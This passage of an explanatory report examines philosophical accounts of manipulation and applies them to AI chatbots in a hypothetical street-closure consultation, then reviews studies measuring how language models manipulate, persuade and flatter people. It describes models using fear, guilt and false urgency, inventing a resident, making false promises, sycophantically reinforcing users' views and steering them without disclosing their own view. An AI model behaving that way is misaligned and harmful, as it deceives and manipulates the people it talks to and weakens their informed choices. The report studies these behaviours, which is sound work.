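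Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulating someone means trying to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain norms: a belief should be true, attention should go to what matters, and an emotion should suit the situation. The relevant norms are the ones the influencer himself accepts for her, much as a liar says what he himself thinks is false. A campaigner who terrifies residents about exhaust fumes because he is terrified himself therefore isn't manipulating them, however exaggerated his fear. Noggle later broadened the account to cover pressure. Nagging, for instance, may get a person to act against her better judgement without changing her beliefs, and he counts this as another kind of mistake.

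Anne Barnhill thinks Noggle is nearly right. She compares a homeowner who bakes cookies before a viewing, so that buyers will like the smell of the house, with a baker who puts fresh cookies by an open window. Only the homeowner manipulates anyone, because the smell of cookies is a good reason to buy cookies but a poor reason to buy a house. Her main change to Noggle's account is to bring in self-interest. In 2014 she defined manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of ideals for them, in ways that typically aren't in the person's self-interest or probably aren't in the present case. If a volunteer persuades the shopkeeper to think only of the extra customers and forget her neighbours, he may have made her excessively selfish, but on this view he hasn't manipulated her.

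Noggle's account requires an intention, because nobody attempts something without one. The word "intentionally" also appears in Barnhill's draft, but not in the 2014 definition as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it. The hidden-influence definition doesn't mention intention either, though "imposing" an influence suggests that somebody imposes it. According to Jongepier and Klenk's *Online manipulation* (2022), philosophers almost always assume that manipulators act intentionally. They may mean only that a manipulator must be able to form intentions, or they may mean that it must have a particular intention, such as to make somebody's beliefs go wrong.

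### Why this seems to clear everybody

A chatbot may meet the first requirement, since some experiments have found internal states in models that guide a task in roughly the way an intention would, though many people would say it doesn't. The second requirement is much harder to meet, because somebody would have to show that the model was trying to inflate the shopkeeper's opinion of her own judgement, and not merely producing the kind of opening that raters had rewarded. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) thinks that researchers are making progress in identifying a model's beliefs, but that its desires and intentions look significantly harder to identify.

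The humans involved usually don't intend to manipulate anyone either. Tarsney imagines a political campaign that uses a model to write an individual text message to each voter. Some of the messages may be misleading without anyone on the staff knowing or wanting this. The shopkeeper's complaint follows the same pattern, with a chatbot instead of text messages.

Yet a strict requirement of intention also excludes people who seem manipulative. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents are a way of making them feel guilty, but Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Small children manipulate their parents before they can form elaborate plans about anyone's state of mind. Marcia Baron therefore thinks it is enough that a person aims to get someone to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it, even if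 he is unaware of this aim.

Baron's version already damages the campaign group's defence. The group aimed to win the shopkeeper over. If it told the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible and never read a transcript, it was arguably reckless about the means, and a council could establish this from the group's instructions and records without any theory of machine minds. The case is harder if the group was more careful. It might have forbidden flattery and read a sample of conversations every week, but missed the one with the shopkeeper. Nobody in the group would then have been reckless, even though the chatbot said the same things to her.

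### Chosen because it works

Klenk's indifference view is meant to cover manipulation without an intention to manipulate. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024), a short statement of the view, defines manipulation as influence that is aimed at a goal but whose means are not explained by the purpose of revealing reasons to the target. To reveal a reason is to show somebody why she should believe or do something. A manipulator may sometimes reveal reasons, but only when that happens to work. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk 2021) had called such influence "careless", a word Klenk later dropped because it suggested laziness, when many manipulators plan meticulously.

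He compares manipulation with bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, since a manipulator is as indifferent to giving good reasons as a bullshitter is to the truth. For instance, a fraudster who poses as someone's child in distress may not particularly want to deceive. The fraudster wants the money and would tell the truth if that were more profitable.

Klenk applies this without relying on intentions, using functions instead. Some web software shows different versions of a page to different visitors and automatically keeps whichever sells most. The winning version may make it difficult to cancel a subscription. The shop's owner wanted only a page that sold well, and may never have looked at the cancellation button. But the software kept the difficult button because of its effect on customers, so the difficulty is not accidental.

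In January 2024, Klenk treated chatbots that adjust their own output to influence people effectively as a future possibility. By the following year, the British persuasion experiments included a chatbot that sent whichever reply a second model predicted would shift the listener most. Whether a reply gave a good reason affected the choice only insofar as good reasons moved people. This is almost exactly what Klenk describes, even though many of the chosen replies were full of accurate facts.

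For less obvious cases, he suggests comparing what the system wrote with what it would have written if its aim had been to reveal reasons. The council could run the same model on the shopkeeper's questions with an instruction to set out the considerations on both sides. If the facts against the closure reappear, the campaign group's instructions had removed them. But the test could easily miss the flattery if post-training caused it, because the model would then probably flatter her under both instructions. Detecting that would require comparing versions of the model with and without the relevant training, which perhaps only the developer can do.

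Klenk also admits that his criterion might make all generative AI manipulative, since a system built to produce probable text wasn't built to reveal reasons. He says this would be no help at all, because there is plausibly a difference between legitimate and illegitimate uses of such systems. One way to avoid this result is to look at what later training rewards. If developers train a model to give correct and well-supported answers, showing people good reasons could become part of the function of its output. Only output explained by something else, such as pleasing raters or meeting a campaign's target, would then count as manipulative.

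### What she would choose if she knew more

Tarsney leaves the speaker out altogether. His test concerns where a statement takes the person who hears it, compared with where she would want to be if she were better informed. She is in what he calls semi-ideal conditions for a question or a choice if:

1. somebody has presented her with all the available information relevant to it, where "available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet; and
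2. she has had enough time to think, given how hard it is.

A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under these conditions. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under the same conditions.

Suppose the shopkeeper thinks there is a 70% chance that the closure will cost her customers, but would put it at 40% if she had read every published study and had a week to think. A chatbot that brings her down to 50% has moved her closer to her informed view. One that frightens her up to 90% has deceived her. One that reassures her down to 5% has also deceived her, because she started 30 points above her informed view and is now 35 points below it. For questions with several possible answers, Tarsney suggests a standard mathematical measure of the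 distance between two sets of probabilities. For choices, ranking the options is enough. If she would have objected to the plan and the chatbot tends to make her withdraw, the message is manipulative when her informed self would consider withdrawing the worse option.

The phrase "for her" is needed because the informed self and the actual self have reason to do different things. A shopkeeper who already knew the delivery rules wouldn't ring the council about them, but she could still recommend that her less informed self make the call.

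These conditions are deliberately modest. They require that the shopkeeper has seen the records, but not that she understood them or reasons well. Under a more demanding standard, somebody would have to decide what a perfectly rational person would conclude. Tarsney thinks this would invite developers and regulators to promote their own beliefs. A model might hide a vaccine's side effects so that people reached the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe. Similarly, a chatbot whose operator was certain that the closure would save lives could conceal its drawbacks from the shopkeeper.

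The standard is also modest enough to test, at least roughly. A citizens' assembly comes fairly close to semi-ideal conditions, so the city could compare the views of residents who had talked to the chatbot with those of assembly members who had considered the same plan. This would show whether the chatbot tended to lead people away from informed opinion, but not what this shopkeeper would have concluded. Tarsney estimates that properly evaluating even one model across many questions would take thousands of hours of human work, so he would train other AI systems to do most of it.

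### When a stranger's face counts as manipulation

Philosophers have good reason to keep intention in their definitions of manipulation, because a definition that mentions only effects on the target would include some accidental influence. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a blog post by the philosophers who wrote *Manipulative Machines*, gives the example of Daniel, who has been sober for three months after leaving a partner he used to drink with. At dinner he sees a stranger who looks like his former partner, and is suddenly desperate to get drunk. The stranger has influenced his desires and bypassed his reasoning, but plainly hasn't manipulated him.

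Their solution is to count behaviour as manipulation only if it tends to bypass people's rational decision-making and this tendency partly explains why the behaviour occurs. The stranger's face fails this test because its effect on Daniel doesn't explain why it looks as it does. But if a video site's algorithm learns to show alarming propaganda because people can't stop watching it, the effect is the reason the propaganda appears, even if the engineer only wanted to show people things they would like. Klenk's requirement that influence be non-accidental serves the same purpose.

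The reply succeeds against Daniel's case, but its implications for the chatbot's flattery are less clear. The model flatters because raters gave flattering answers higher marks. Flattery presumably pleased the raters for much the same reason that it disarms the shopkeeper, and developers collect ratings to predict how users will react, so its effect on the shopkeeper seems to be more than a side effect. But one could argue that the flattery is there because it pleases raters, who weren't residents and whom nobody was trying to persuade about a street. "Function" therefore needs nearly as much interpretation as "intention" did, and a developer and a complainant could easily disagree about it.

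Tarsney's definition has no such clause, so the objection to it is stronger. Suppose a model drafts the council's own notice and writes that vans may use the back lane until noon, when the real limit is eleven. In ordinary English this is an error, but his definition counts it as deceptive because it tends to mislead, even though nobody gains from it and nothing selected it for its effect.

He answers that he is proposing a standard for AI, not describing ordinary English, and that this standard should be stricter than the one for people. People tolerate a good deal of mild deception from one another. A lawyer says she is confident of winning when she isn't, and a car maker advertises one safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. Listeners expect this and adjust for it, and people are roughly equal in their ability to mislead one another, so the damage stays manageable.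 AI models may not be our equals in this. They can write to millions of people individually, they may become better at misleading without saying anything false, and people may come to trust them as blindly as drivers trust a navigation app. We also can't count on rival persuaders to cancel each other out, because one side may get a better system a few months before the other.

Models' throughput advantage over expert debaters supports the argument about equality. Tarsney also cites reasons for a higher standard from earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues: AI systems could probably meet it consistently, nobody has much interest in protecting a machine's right to lie, and checking a machine's honesty could take far fewer resources than checking a person's.

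These are good reasons to be stricter with a chatbot than with a volunteer, but the policy has a drawback. The traders' association might have twenty talkative members and no chatbot, while the campaign group has three members and a chatbot. If the council corrects every one-sided statement from the chatbot and none from the traders, it changes the balance between the two sides. The council could reduce the problem by asking each side to present the other's main points. Tarsney would attach context to one-sided AI messages rather than ban them, and let people judge.

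### Four conversations about the street

The accounts disagree least about fabrication and most about honest-looking persuasion, as four versions of the shopkeeper's conversation make clear.

In the first case, the chatbot compliments the shopkeeper before every argument. She can see the compliments, so on the hidden-influence account they are manipulative only if she couldn't easily notice their effect on her. On Noggle's 1996 account, the chatbot doesn't manipulate her, because nobody tried to. On Barnhill's 2014 wording, it does if the compliments make her trust the arguments more than they deserve. Barnhill's draft names vanity and insecurity among the weaknesses that manipulative flattery exploits. On Klenk's account, the compliments are clearly manipulative, because praise for the shopkeeper's judgement gives her no reason to want the street closed. Tarsney would first need to know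 whether she ended up further from the choice she would make if informed.

In the second, the chatbot says nothing false. It gives the shopkeeper thirty facts in favour of the closure in ten minutes, none against, and no time to look anything up. She can see these facts but not the ones it left out. If the chatbot says which campaign it works for, she can easily guess that it left some out, and the influence is no longer hidden in the relevant way. Noggle thinks people should attend to everything relevant, so one-sided attention is a faulty state, but on his account the influence is manipulative only if the campaign group is trying to produce that state. A group that sincerely believes the other facts don't matter is not trying to do so. Barnhill's draft contains a similar case, in which a member of Congress buries her audience in unfamiliar programmes and acronyms and then shows a chart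 with a single falling red line. Barnhill calls this manipulation because people who are overwhelmed will seize on whatever makes sense of the confusion. The comparison isn't exact, because each of the chatbot's facts may be clear, but the pace leaves the shopkeeper similarly dependent on the chatbot's conclusion.

On Klenk's view, presenting facts can be manipulative if the system chose them for their effect. Tarsney counts an unrepresentative selection of facts as a way to deceive without lying. His standard also explains why the speed is a problem, since informed choice requires time. But he would find nothing wrong if the thirty facts supported the same conclusion as the full evidence.

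The third chatbot tells her about a neighbour two doors down who uses a wheelchair and can't cross the road for traffic, but no such neighbour exists. The shopkeeper doesn't know this and can't easily find out, so the influence is hidden. Noggle treats lying as a kind of manipulation, but if the model made the neighbour up without anyone's instruction, there was again no attempt to manipulate. Barnhill thinks that lying alone isn't manipulation and deserves its own name. But the false story also makes the shopkeeper feel sympathy for a person who doesn't exist, which could count as manipulation on Barnhill's account. On Klenk's account, the answer depends on whether the story appeared because such stories persuade, and it would be odd if it had appeared for any other reason. Tarsney would call the story deceptive about the neighbour, and also manipulative if it led the shopkeeper to a choice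 she would reject once informed.

In the fourth, the chatbot learns that the shopkeeper worries about deliveries and tells her, correctly, that her supplier's vans can use the back lane in the morning. She changes her mind. If she had read everything and thought it over, she would have supported the closure anyway.

| Account | Flattery that raters liked | True, one-sided, too fast to check | An invented neighbour | A view she would hold if well informed |
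|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Only if she couldn't easily notice its effect | Only if she can't easily tell whose side it is on | Yes | No |
| Attempt to induce a faulty state (Noggle, 1996) | No | Only if the group wants her view distorted | Only if somebody wanted her deceived | No |
| Falling short of ideals (Barnhill, 2014) | Yes, if it earns the arguments too much trust | Probably | Yes, for the misplaced sympathy | No |
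| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Yes, if the system chose the facts for their effect | Yes, if the story is there to persuade | Yes, if the system chose the argument for its effect |
| Informed choice (Tarsney) | Only if it leads her away from it | Only if the missing facts or more time would change her choice | Deceptive; manipulative if it leads her away from her informed choice | No |

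Only Klenk might object to the fourth conversation, and his objection looks harsh, because the shopkeeper got a true and relevant answer to her own question. Klenk defends it with a case from Moti Gorin. A politician discovers that her voters care about the environment and respond to good arguments, so she gives them good arguments for protecting it. She doesn't care about the environment herself, or about whether her arguments are sound, and would have said something else to different voters. Many people feel that she is using her voters. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk adds that a person can have a complaint even when she ends up with a true belief. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello could still complain that Iago's scheming had led him to the truth in a bad way.

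Othello's complaint is convincing because Iago lied to him and planted evidence. Without such deception, it is harder to say what the shopkeeper has to complain about. Klenk's verdict does capture a fact about the chatbot: it gives good reasons only when they persuade, and it will give the next resident bad ones if those persuade better. That matters to a council deciding whether to allow the chatbot in its consultation, but it is a weak reason to tell the shopkeeper that her change of mind doesn't count.

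Tarsney's verdicts have the opposite weakness, because he judges a conversation by its outcome. He would not object if the first chatbot had flattered the shopkeeper into the view she would hold when informed, and he says he has no objection to systems that use intuitions and mental shortcuts to guide people to wise choices. This may be acceptable for someone choosing a pension, but in public deliberation people are supposed to give one another reasons. If a councillor asks the shopkeeper why she now supports the closure, a flattered shopkeeper may have no reason to give, while the one who heard about the back lane can give him a reason that he can check.

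Some philosophers doubt that any single definition of manipulation will fit every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill has suggested that in applied ethics, defining manipulation is often less important than identifying the feature of an influence that prompts the charge and asking whether that feature is a problem. A council could easily follow this advice by making separate rules against invented residents, undisclosed clients and a pace nobody can keep up with. These rules would do more than a general ban on "manipulation", because the two sides would dispute what the word meant.

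### What the law and the developers forbid

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some uses of AI. One ban covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and cause them to take one they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause somebody significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, with the same wording about objective or effect and the same threshold of harm.

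The words "or the effect" mean that a complainant needn't prove that anyone wanted to distort her behaviour. The Act's preamble adds that providers and deployers needn't have intended the harm. Although "purposefully" seems to require that at least the technique be intentional, the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the word broadly to include systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or human feedback without anybody intending it. On that reading, the flattering chatbot could fall under the ban even though it learned to flatter by accident.

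Such a system will usually fall below Article 5's threshold of harm. The preamble refers to important damage to people's health or finances, which a shopkeeper does not suffer by withdrawing a comment. If the street closes and she goes out of business, she suffers serious financial harm, but the councillors' vote caused it, and they might have voted the same way after reading her comment. Thousands of small shifts in opinion could greatly affect a consultation without significantly harming any one resident. Article 5 therefore resembles Tarsney's standard in that it depends on effects, but it would not prohibit most of the conversations he worries about.

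Developers' own rules have no such threshold. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, prohibited a model from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, for example through psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts or selective emphasis. They separately told models not to flatter people. They allowed persuasive political writing for a general audience, but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them. OpenAI revises the document from time to time, so the wording may have changed.

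The phrase "an agenda of its own" does not cover the shopkeeper's conversation, where the agenda belongs to the campaign group. OpenAI dealt with some such cases through its rules for customers, which from October 2025 barred the use of its services for political campaigning and lobbying. A campaign group could avoid the rule by running a model with openly available weights.

Anthropic published a "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026. It tells Claude not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, it should take this as a sign that something has gone wrong. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests, for instance by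 having it manipulate them with false urgency. The constitution doesn't treat persuasive writing as dishonest when a user has asked for it, which suits a resident who wants help with a speech. The shopkeeper hasn't asked for a one-sided case, and a rule written for the person who requests persuasion doesn't obviously settle what Claude owes the person who receives it.

The disclosure test shares a weakness with the hidden-influence account. A model can hesitate to disclose an influence only if it recognises the influence, so a model that compliments everybody out of habit may find nothing to disclose.

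The council can't retrain the model, but it can ask for disclosure. Tarsney proposes that anyone who publishes AI-generated content should have to say which version of which model produced it, supply the instructions behind it and keep the full unedited output on record. Seeing the instructions would be especially useful in a consultation, because residents could tell whether the chatbot had been told to answer questions about the plan accurately, including its drawbacks, or to use whatever changes people's minds. But the compliments wouldn't appear in the instructions, because the campaign group never asked for them.

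## How manipulation is measured

The council can test the campaign group's chatbot for manipulation without knowing what anyone intended. It can search transcripts for tactics such as guilt and false urgency. It can measure how far residents' opinions and actions change. Or it can check whether opinions change in the same way as when people discuss the plan in a process that most of the city already accepts as fair.

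### Process harm and outcome harm

In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) examined both the means and the effects of manipulation. They distinguish two kinds of harm. Manipulation does process harm when it subverts someone's judgement, even if she doesn't change her mind or her actions. It does outcome harm when it changes what she believes or does in a way that is against her interests. If the chatbot tried to frighten the shopkeeper into withdrawing her comment and she sent it anyway, she suffered only process harm.

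The researchers measured both process harm and outcome harm by proxy. For process harm, they counted how many of the model's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, attempts to make people doubt their own perception, and attempts to make them doubt the people and institutions around them. For outcome harm, they measured changes in belief and behaviour, because they couldn't ethically cause real harm in an experiment. The results therefore don't show whether anyone was worse off.

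The nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants first answered a question on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how strongly they supported a policy, how they would split an investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two nutritional supplements they preferred. About a third then read a set of cards whose arguments favoured one option. The rest discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model had a covert goal in all of these conversations. In half of them, the researchers instructed it to pursue that goal with manipulative cues, and in the other half they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

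Afterwards, participants gave their view again and could act on it. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a non-profit that shared their view. In the finance studies, they could stake bonus money on their chosen investments, and in the health studies they could spend it on a trial of the supplement. The researchers told them at the end that the non-profits, funds and supplements didn't exist.

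The table shows how many of the participants who had started on the other side crossed the midpoint of the scale.

| Subject | After reading cards | After talking to a model with only a covert goal | After talking to a model told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy, the chatbot outperformed the cards under either set of instructions, and the difference between the two was too small to distinguish from chance. Petitions followed the same pattern, with 34% of people willing to sign one after reading the cards and 39% or 40% after talking to the chatbot, depending on its instructions. Donations rose slightly but not reliably. The chatbot had its largest effect in finance, where it also got more people to risk their bonus. In health, only the chatbot told to manipulate got more people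 to switch than the cards did. The chatbot given only a goal did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model stiff on medical subjects, and participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were also more persuasive than the other cards, so the chatbot was compared with a stronger baseline. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India differed significantly from those in the US or the UK. Tests of a supplier's chatbot on investors in India would therefore give a British council little evidence of how it would influence residents' views on their high street.

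### Three times the cues, about the same success

The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. The instructed model used cues more than three times as often but changed barely more minds.

Some cues may have backfired. People were less likely to shift in the direction the model was pushing in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and the model may, for instance, have appealed to guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for having tested so many correlations.

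A tester who only counted cues would rate one version of this chatbot as far more manipulative than the other, although about the same share of people changed sides after talking to each. A developer could also train the eight cues out of a model, report a much better score and sell a chatbot that was just as persuasive. Counting cues is still useful, because manipulation can wrong a person even when it fails. On that view, the 8.8% is a serious result, since nobody had told the model to use those tactics. But a council can't infer from a low count that a chatbot has little influence on residents.

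The count also depends on which cues are on the list and who applies it. The eight cues don't include flattery or a one-sided choice of true facts. Another model did the counting. It labelled clear examples correctly 95% of the time, but matched human raters only 57% of the time on a set of borderline cases. People agreed with each other no better on these cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance, experts' agreement with the model was 0.15, and their agreement with laypeople was slightly below zero.

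Measuring only the effect, on the other hand, can count good arguments as manipulation, because they change minds too. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. They suggest that the chatbot was so persuasive in finance partly because a conversation helped people engage with technical details. If so, some of the people who moved their money understood the funds better, which is hardly harmful.

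A model's record in one setting is also a poor guide to its behaviour in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings, from negotiations to office-style tasks, and ranked the models by how often they manipulated in each setting. The rankings from different settings had an average correlation of 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. *CogManip* (2026), a test built on longer conversations, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and two other models significantly higher manipulation scores than the other nine. Those four may not be the worst in a council's consultation about traffic.

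*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested means and effect together by labelling a manipulative chatbot's tactics during the conversation. Participants who saw no labels moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, while those who saw them moved only 3.3 points. If pointing out an influence removes most of it, people were probably not responding to reasons they would stand by. But the labels may also have made participants suspicious of everything the chatbot wrote. A stricter test would put similar labels on sound arguments and check whether they still persuaded people.

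### A standard borrowed from Deliberative Polls

The tactics used to persuade people and how far their opinions shift don't show whether they ended up with a better-considered view. Applying Tarsney's definition of manipulation requires some idea of what people would think if they were better informed, which a Deliberative Poll can estimate.

Organisers of a Deliberative Poll first survey a random, representative sample of citizens. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the question in small groups with people who may disagree with them, and question experts from competing sides. Afterwards, they retake the survey. The change between the two surveys gives some idea of how the wider public's opinion would move if everyone had the time and information to consider the question. Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s, and organisers have since held more than 150 such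 polls in 50 countries.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) treat these changes of opinion as a standard for judging AI. Their main reason is that people who disagree about taxes can still agree on a fair way to discuss them, so nobody has to decide in advance which way opinion should move. Participants also tend to know more by the end, and plausibly change their minds because they have recognised good reasons to.

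*DeliberationBench* used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. More than half concerned how chatbots should behave, and others concerned taxes, benefits, voting and energy. In the study, 4,088 Americans each rated a group of related proposals before and after a text conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. A quarter of the participants talked about travel instead of policy. According to the supplement, the models' only instruction for the policy conversations was not to disclose their name or maker. The study invited participants to explore their own views with the chatbot as a discussion partner.

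Average opinion tended to move in the same direction after these conversations as it had in the polls. This held for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01), so chance is unlikely to explain either result. There was no such association among people who had talked about travel, which suggests that it came from the content of the discussion and not just from using a chatbot. The six models influenced people in much the same way, although participants enjoyed some much more than others.

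The standard deviation of opinions, a measure of their spread, rose by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10 after the chatbot conversations, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the Deliberative Polls. The polls had also narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points, while the chatbots left it almost unchanged. The evidence that the chatbots increased the spread is weaker than the evidence that they didn't reduce it, because the rise wasn't quite distinguishable from the change among people who had discussed travel (p = 0.07).

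Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible cause, though they didn't test this. A model may agree with people more readily than a stranger with the opposite politics would, and so may do less to bring the two sides together.

### The right direction for the wrong reasons

A comparison of averages doesn't show how individual opinions changed. Suppose support for closing the street rises by one point on average after residents talk to a chatbot. Every resident may have moved up one point after learning something about the plan. Or half may have moved up four points and the other half down two, because the chatbot reinforced what each of them already thought. In both cases, the chatbot's average effect would match that of a Deliberative Poll that also raised support by one point.

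A chatbot could move every resident exactly as taking part in the poll would have, but by different means. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a shorter essay on the project, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt concede that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. They therefore don't want developers to train models to match the polls perfectly, but they would be concerned about a model whose influence is unrelated to the polls or runs against them. They recommend using the comparison alongside other tests, such as whether a model leads people to believe more true things and whether it represents different viewpoints fairly.

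This caution is right, and it limits what the positive result can prove. The standard also has weaknesses. Someone has to choose the briefing materials and experts for each poll, and a different random sample might have changed its mind in a different way. Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed too much since the last poll. A well-informed model might even improve on a poll by telling people something the experts had missed, and it would be wrong to mark it down for that.

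The main obstacle for the city is that nobody has held a Deliberative Poll about its shopping street. If the council organised one to test the chatbot, it would also learn what informed residents think of the closure, which would probably be more useful to the councillors than the chatbot's score.

### When nobody asks a model to persuade

The models in that experiment shifted opinions without being told to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined how models persuade in such conversations. The study simulated 6,000 conversations, with AI writing both sides, based on 40 questions from Reddit forums on politics, marketing, mental health and simple explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, itself one of the five models tested, then checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques. It found at least one in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies that models wrote without an instruction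 to persuade.

That figure is less alarming than it looks, because the techniques counted include logical argument, which appeared in 68.9% of replies, and the use of evidence. A doctor who explains why a patient should finish a course of antibiotics would also be counted. Of the popular Reddit comments on the same questions, 63.4% contained a technique, and these comments relied more on negative emotion and personal testimony. Poungpeth and colleagues point out that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message persuades anyone.

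The comparison with models told to persuade is more useful. Those models slanted their framing 18.4 percentage points more often and largely stopped encouraging the user to reflect, which fell by 17.6 points to only 3.7% of replies. A council could easily check whether a chatbot discussing an issue with residents ever suggests that they think it over.

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model shifts people's opinions without being told to persuade them. They asked 616 adults in the UK whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most participants then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. The researchers either told the model to maintain one of the two positions or gave it no position. Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards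 "not far enough" when the model held that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it held the other. When the model had no assigned position, they moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

This drift alone doesn't amount to manipulation. People might move the same way after a week of balanced reading, and the study didn't compare the two. It does show that an operator can influence opinion by setting up a model, even without giving it a view.

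The researchers also looked for sycophancy, which they defined as reinforcing the user's opinion and avoiding any real challenge to it. They found it in roughly nine out of ten conversations. It made people feel that the model agreed with them, and they enjoyed the conversation more and rated the model as more persuasive. But it was not associated with how much their opinions changed. Frantzi and colleagues compare this to a poker face, because the model stayed friendly whether or not it had a strong argument. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it engaged with the reasons of only 24.5% of the people who disagreed. When it argued the opposite, it engaged with the reasons of 82.7%. People found it about equally persuasive in both roles.

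The shopkeeper's complaint now looks weaker, since the compliments may have made her conversation pleasant without changing her mind. But the researchers could easily have missed an effect because so few conversations lacked sycophancy. They also didn't assign sycophancy at random, and they studied only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

Newer models can also steer people, usually without disclosing that they have a view. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6, on 220 questions without a correct answer. Each model first had to pick a side. When asked for the best case for either side, all six argued both about equally well. In another test, a user mentioned leaning one way and asked for help thinking the question through. If the user disagreed with the model's choice, 46%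 of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% if the user agreed. A model that was only testing users' reasoning would have criticised both groups equally often. Of the replies that argued against the user, 85% did not disclose that the model had a view.

The models differed most on public policy. GPT-5.6 Terra and two others mostly went along with the user, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B usually reached no verdict. Only Grok 4.6 clearly argued for its own position. Pradhan and colleagues note that developers usually test for political bias by asking a model to argue each side, a test all six models would pass. The campaign group's chatbot is instructed to argue for the closure, so its underlying preference probably matters little. A model's preference could matter much more if the shopkeeper asks a general-purpose assistant whether she should object.

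### Testing the chatbot about the street

Suppose the council could run all three tests on the campaign group's chatbot. The table applies them to messages the chatbot might send the shopkeeper.

| What the chatbot writes | Counting the eight cues | Measuring the effect | Comparing with a Deliberative Poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compliment before every argument | Misses it, because flattery isn't on the list | Catches it if residents move less when the compliments are gone | Misses it if opinion moves as it did in the poll |
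| Thirty true facts for the closure, none against | Misses it | Shows how far residents move, but not that facts are missing | Catches it if the missing facts swayed people in the poll |
| A story about a neighbour in a wheelchair who doesn't exist | Catches it only if the story also appeals to guilt or fear | Shows that the story works, but not that it is false | Catches it only if the story moves opinion away from the poll's result |
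| A promise of taxi vouchers that the council never offered | Catches it as a false promise | Shows that the promise works, but not that it is false | Catches it only if the promise moves opinion away from the poll's result |
| A correct answer about vans and the back lane | Raises no alarm | Counts it as influence like any other | Raises no alarm if informed residents found it convincing too |

To find out whether the compliments matter, the council would have to randomly assign volunteers to the campaign's chatbot or to a copy that pays no compliments, and compare how many in each group withdraw their objections. It would need many volunteers, since even the DeepMind policy studies, with 3,603 participants, couldn't distinguish the effects of two very different sets of instructions. A city that receives 4,000 comments can't run an experiment on that scale, so it would have to ask the supplier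 for results, preferably from a consultation much like its own.

None of the three tests systematically checks whether the chatbot's statements are true, though this would take much less work than the tests themselves. An official who searched the transcripts for promises about the council would soon find the one about taxi vouchers, and could ask the campaign group for the name of the neighbour in the wheelchair.

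The effect test and the poll comparison also produce averages, but the shopkeeper is complaining about one conversation. A chatbot that is harmless to most residents may still have misled her. Somebody at the council would have to read her transcript to answer her complaint.

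## The objection that deliberation favours skilled speakers

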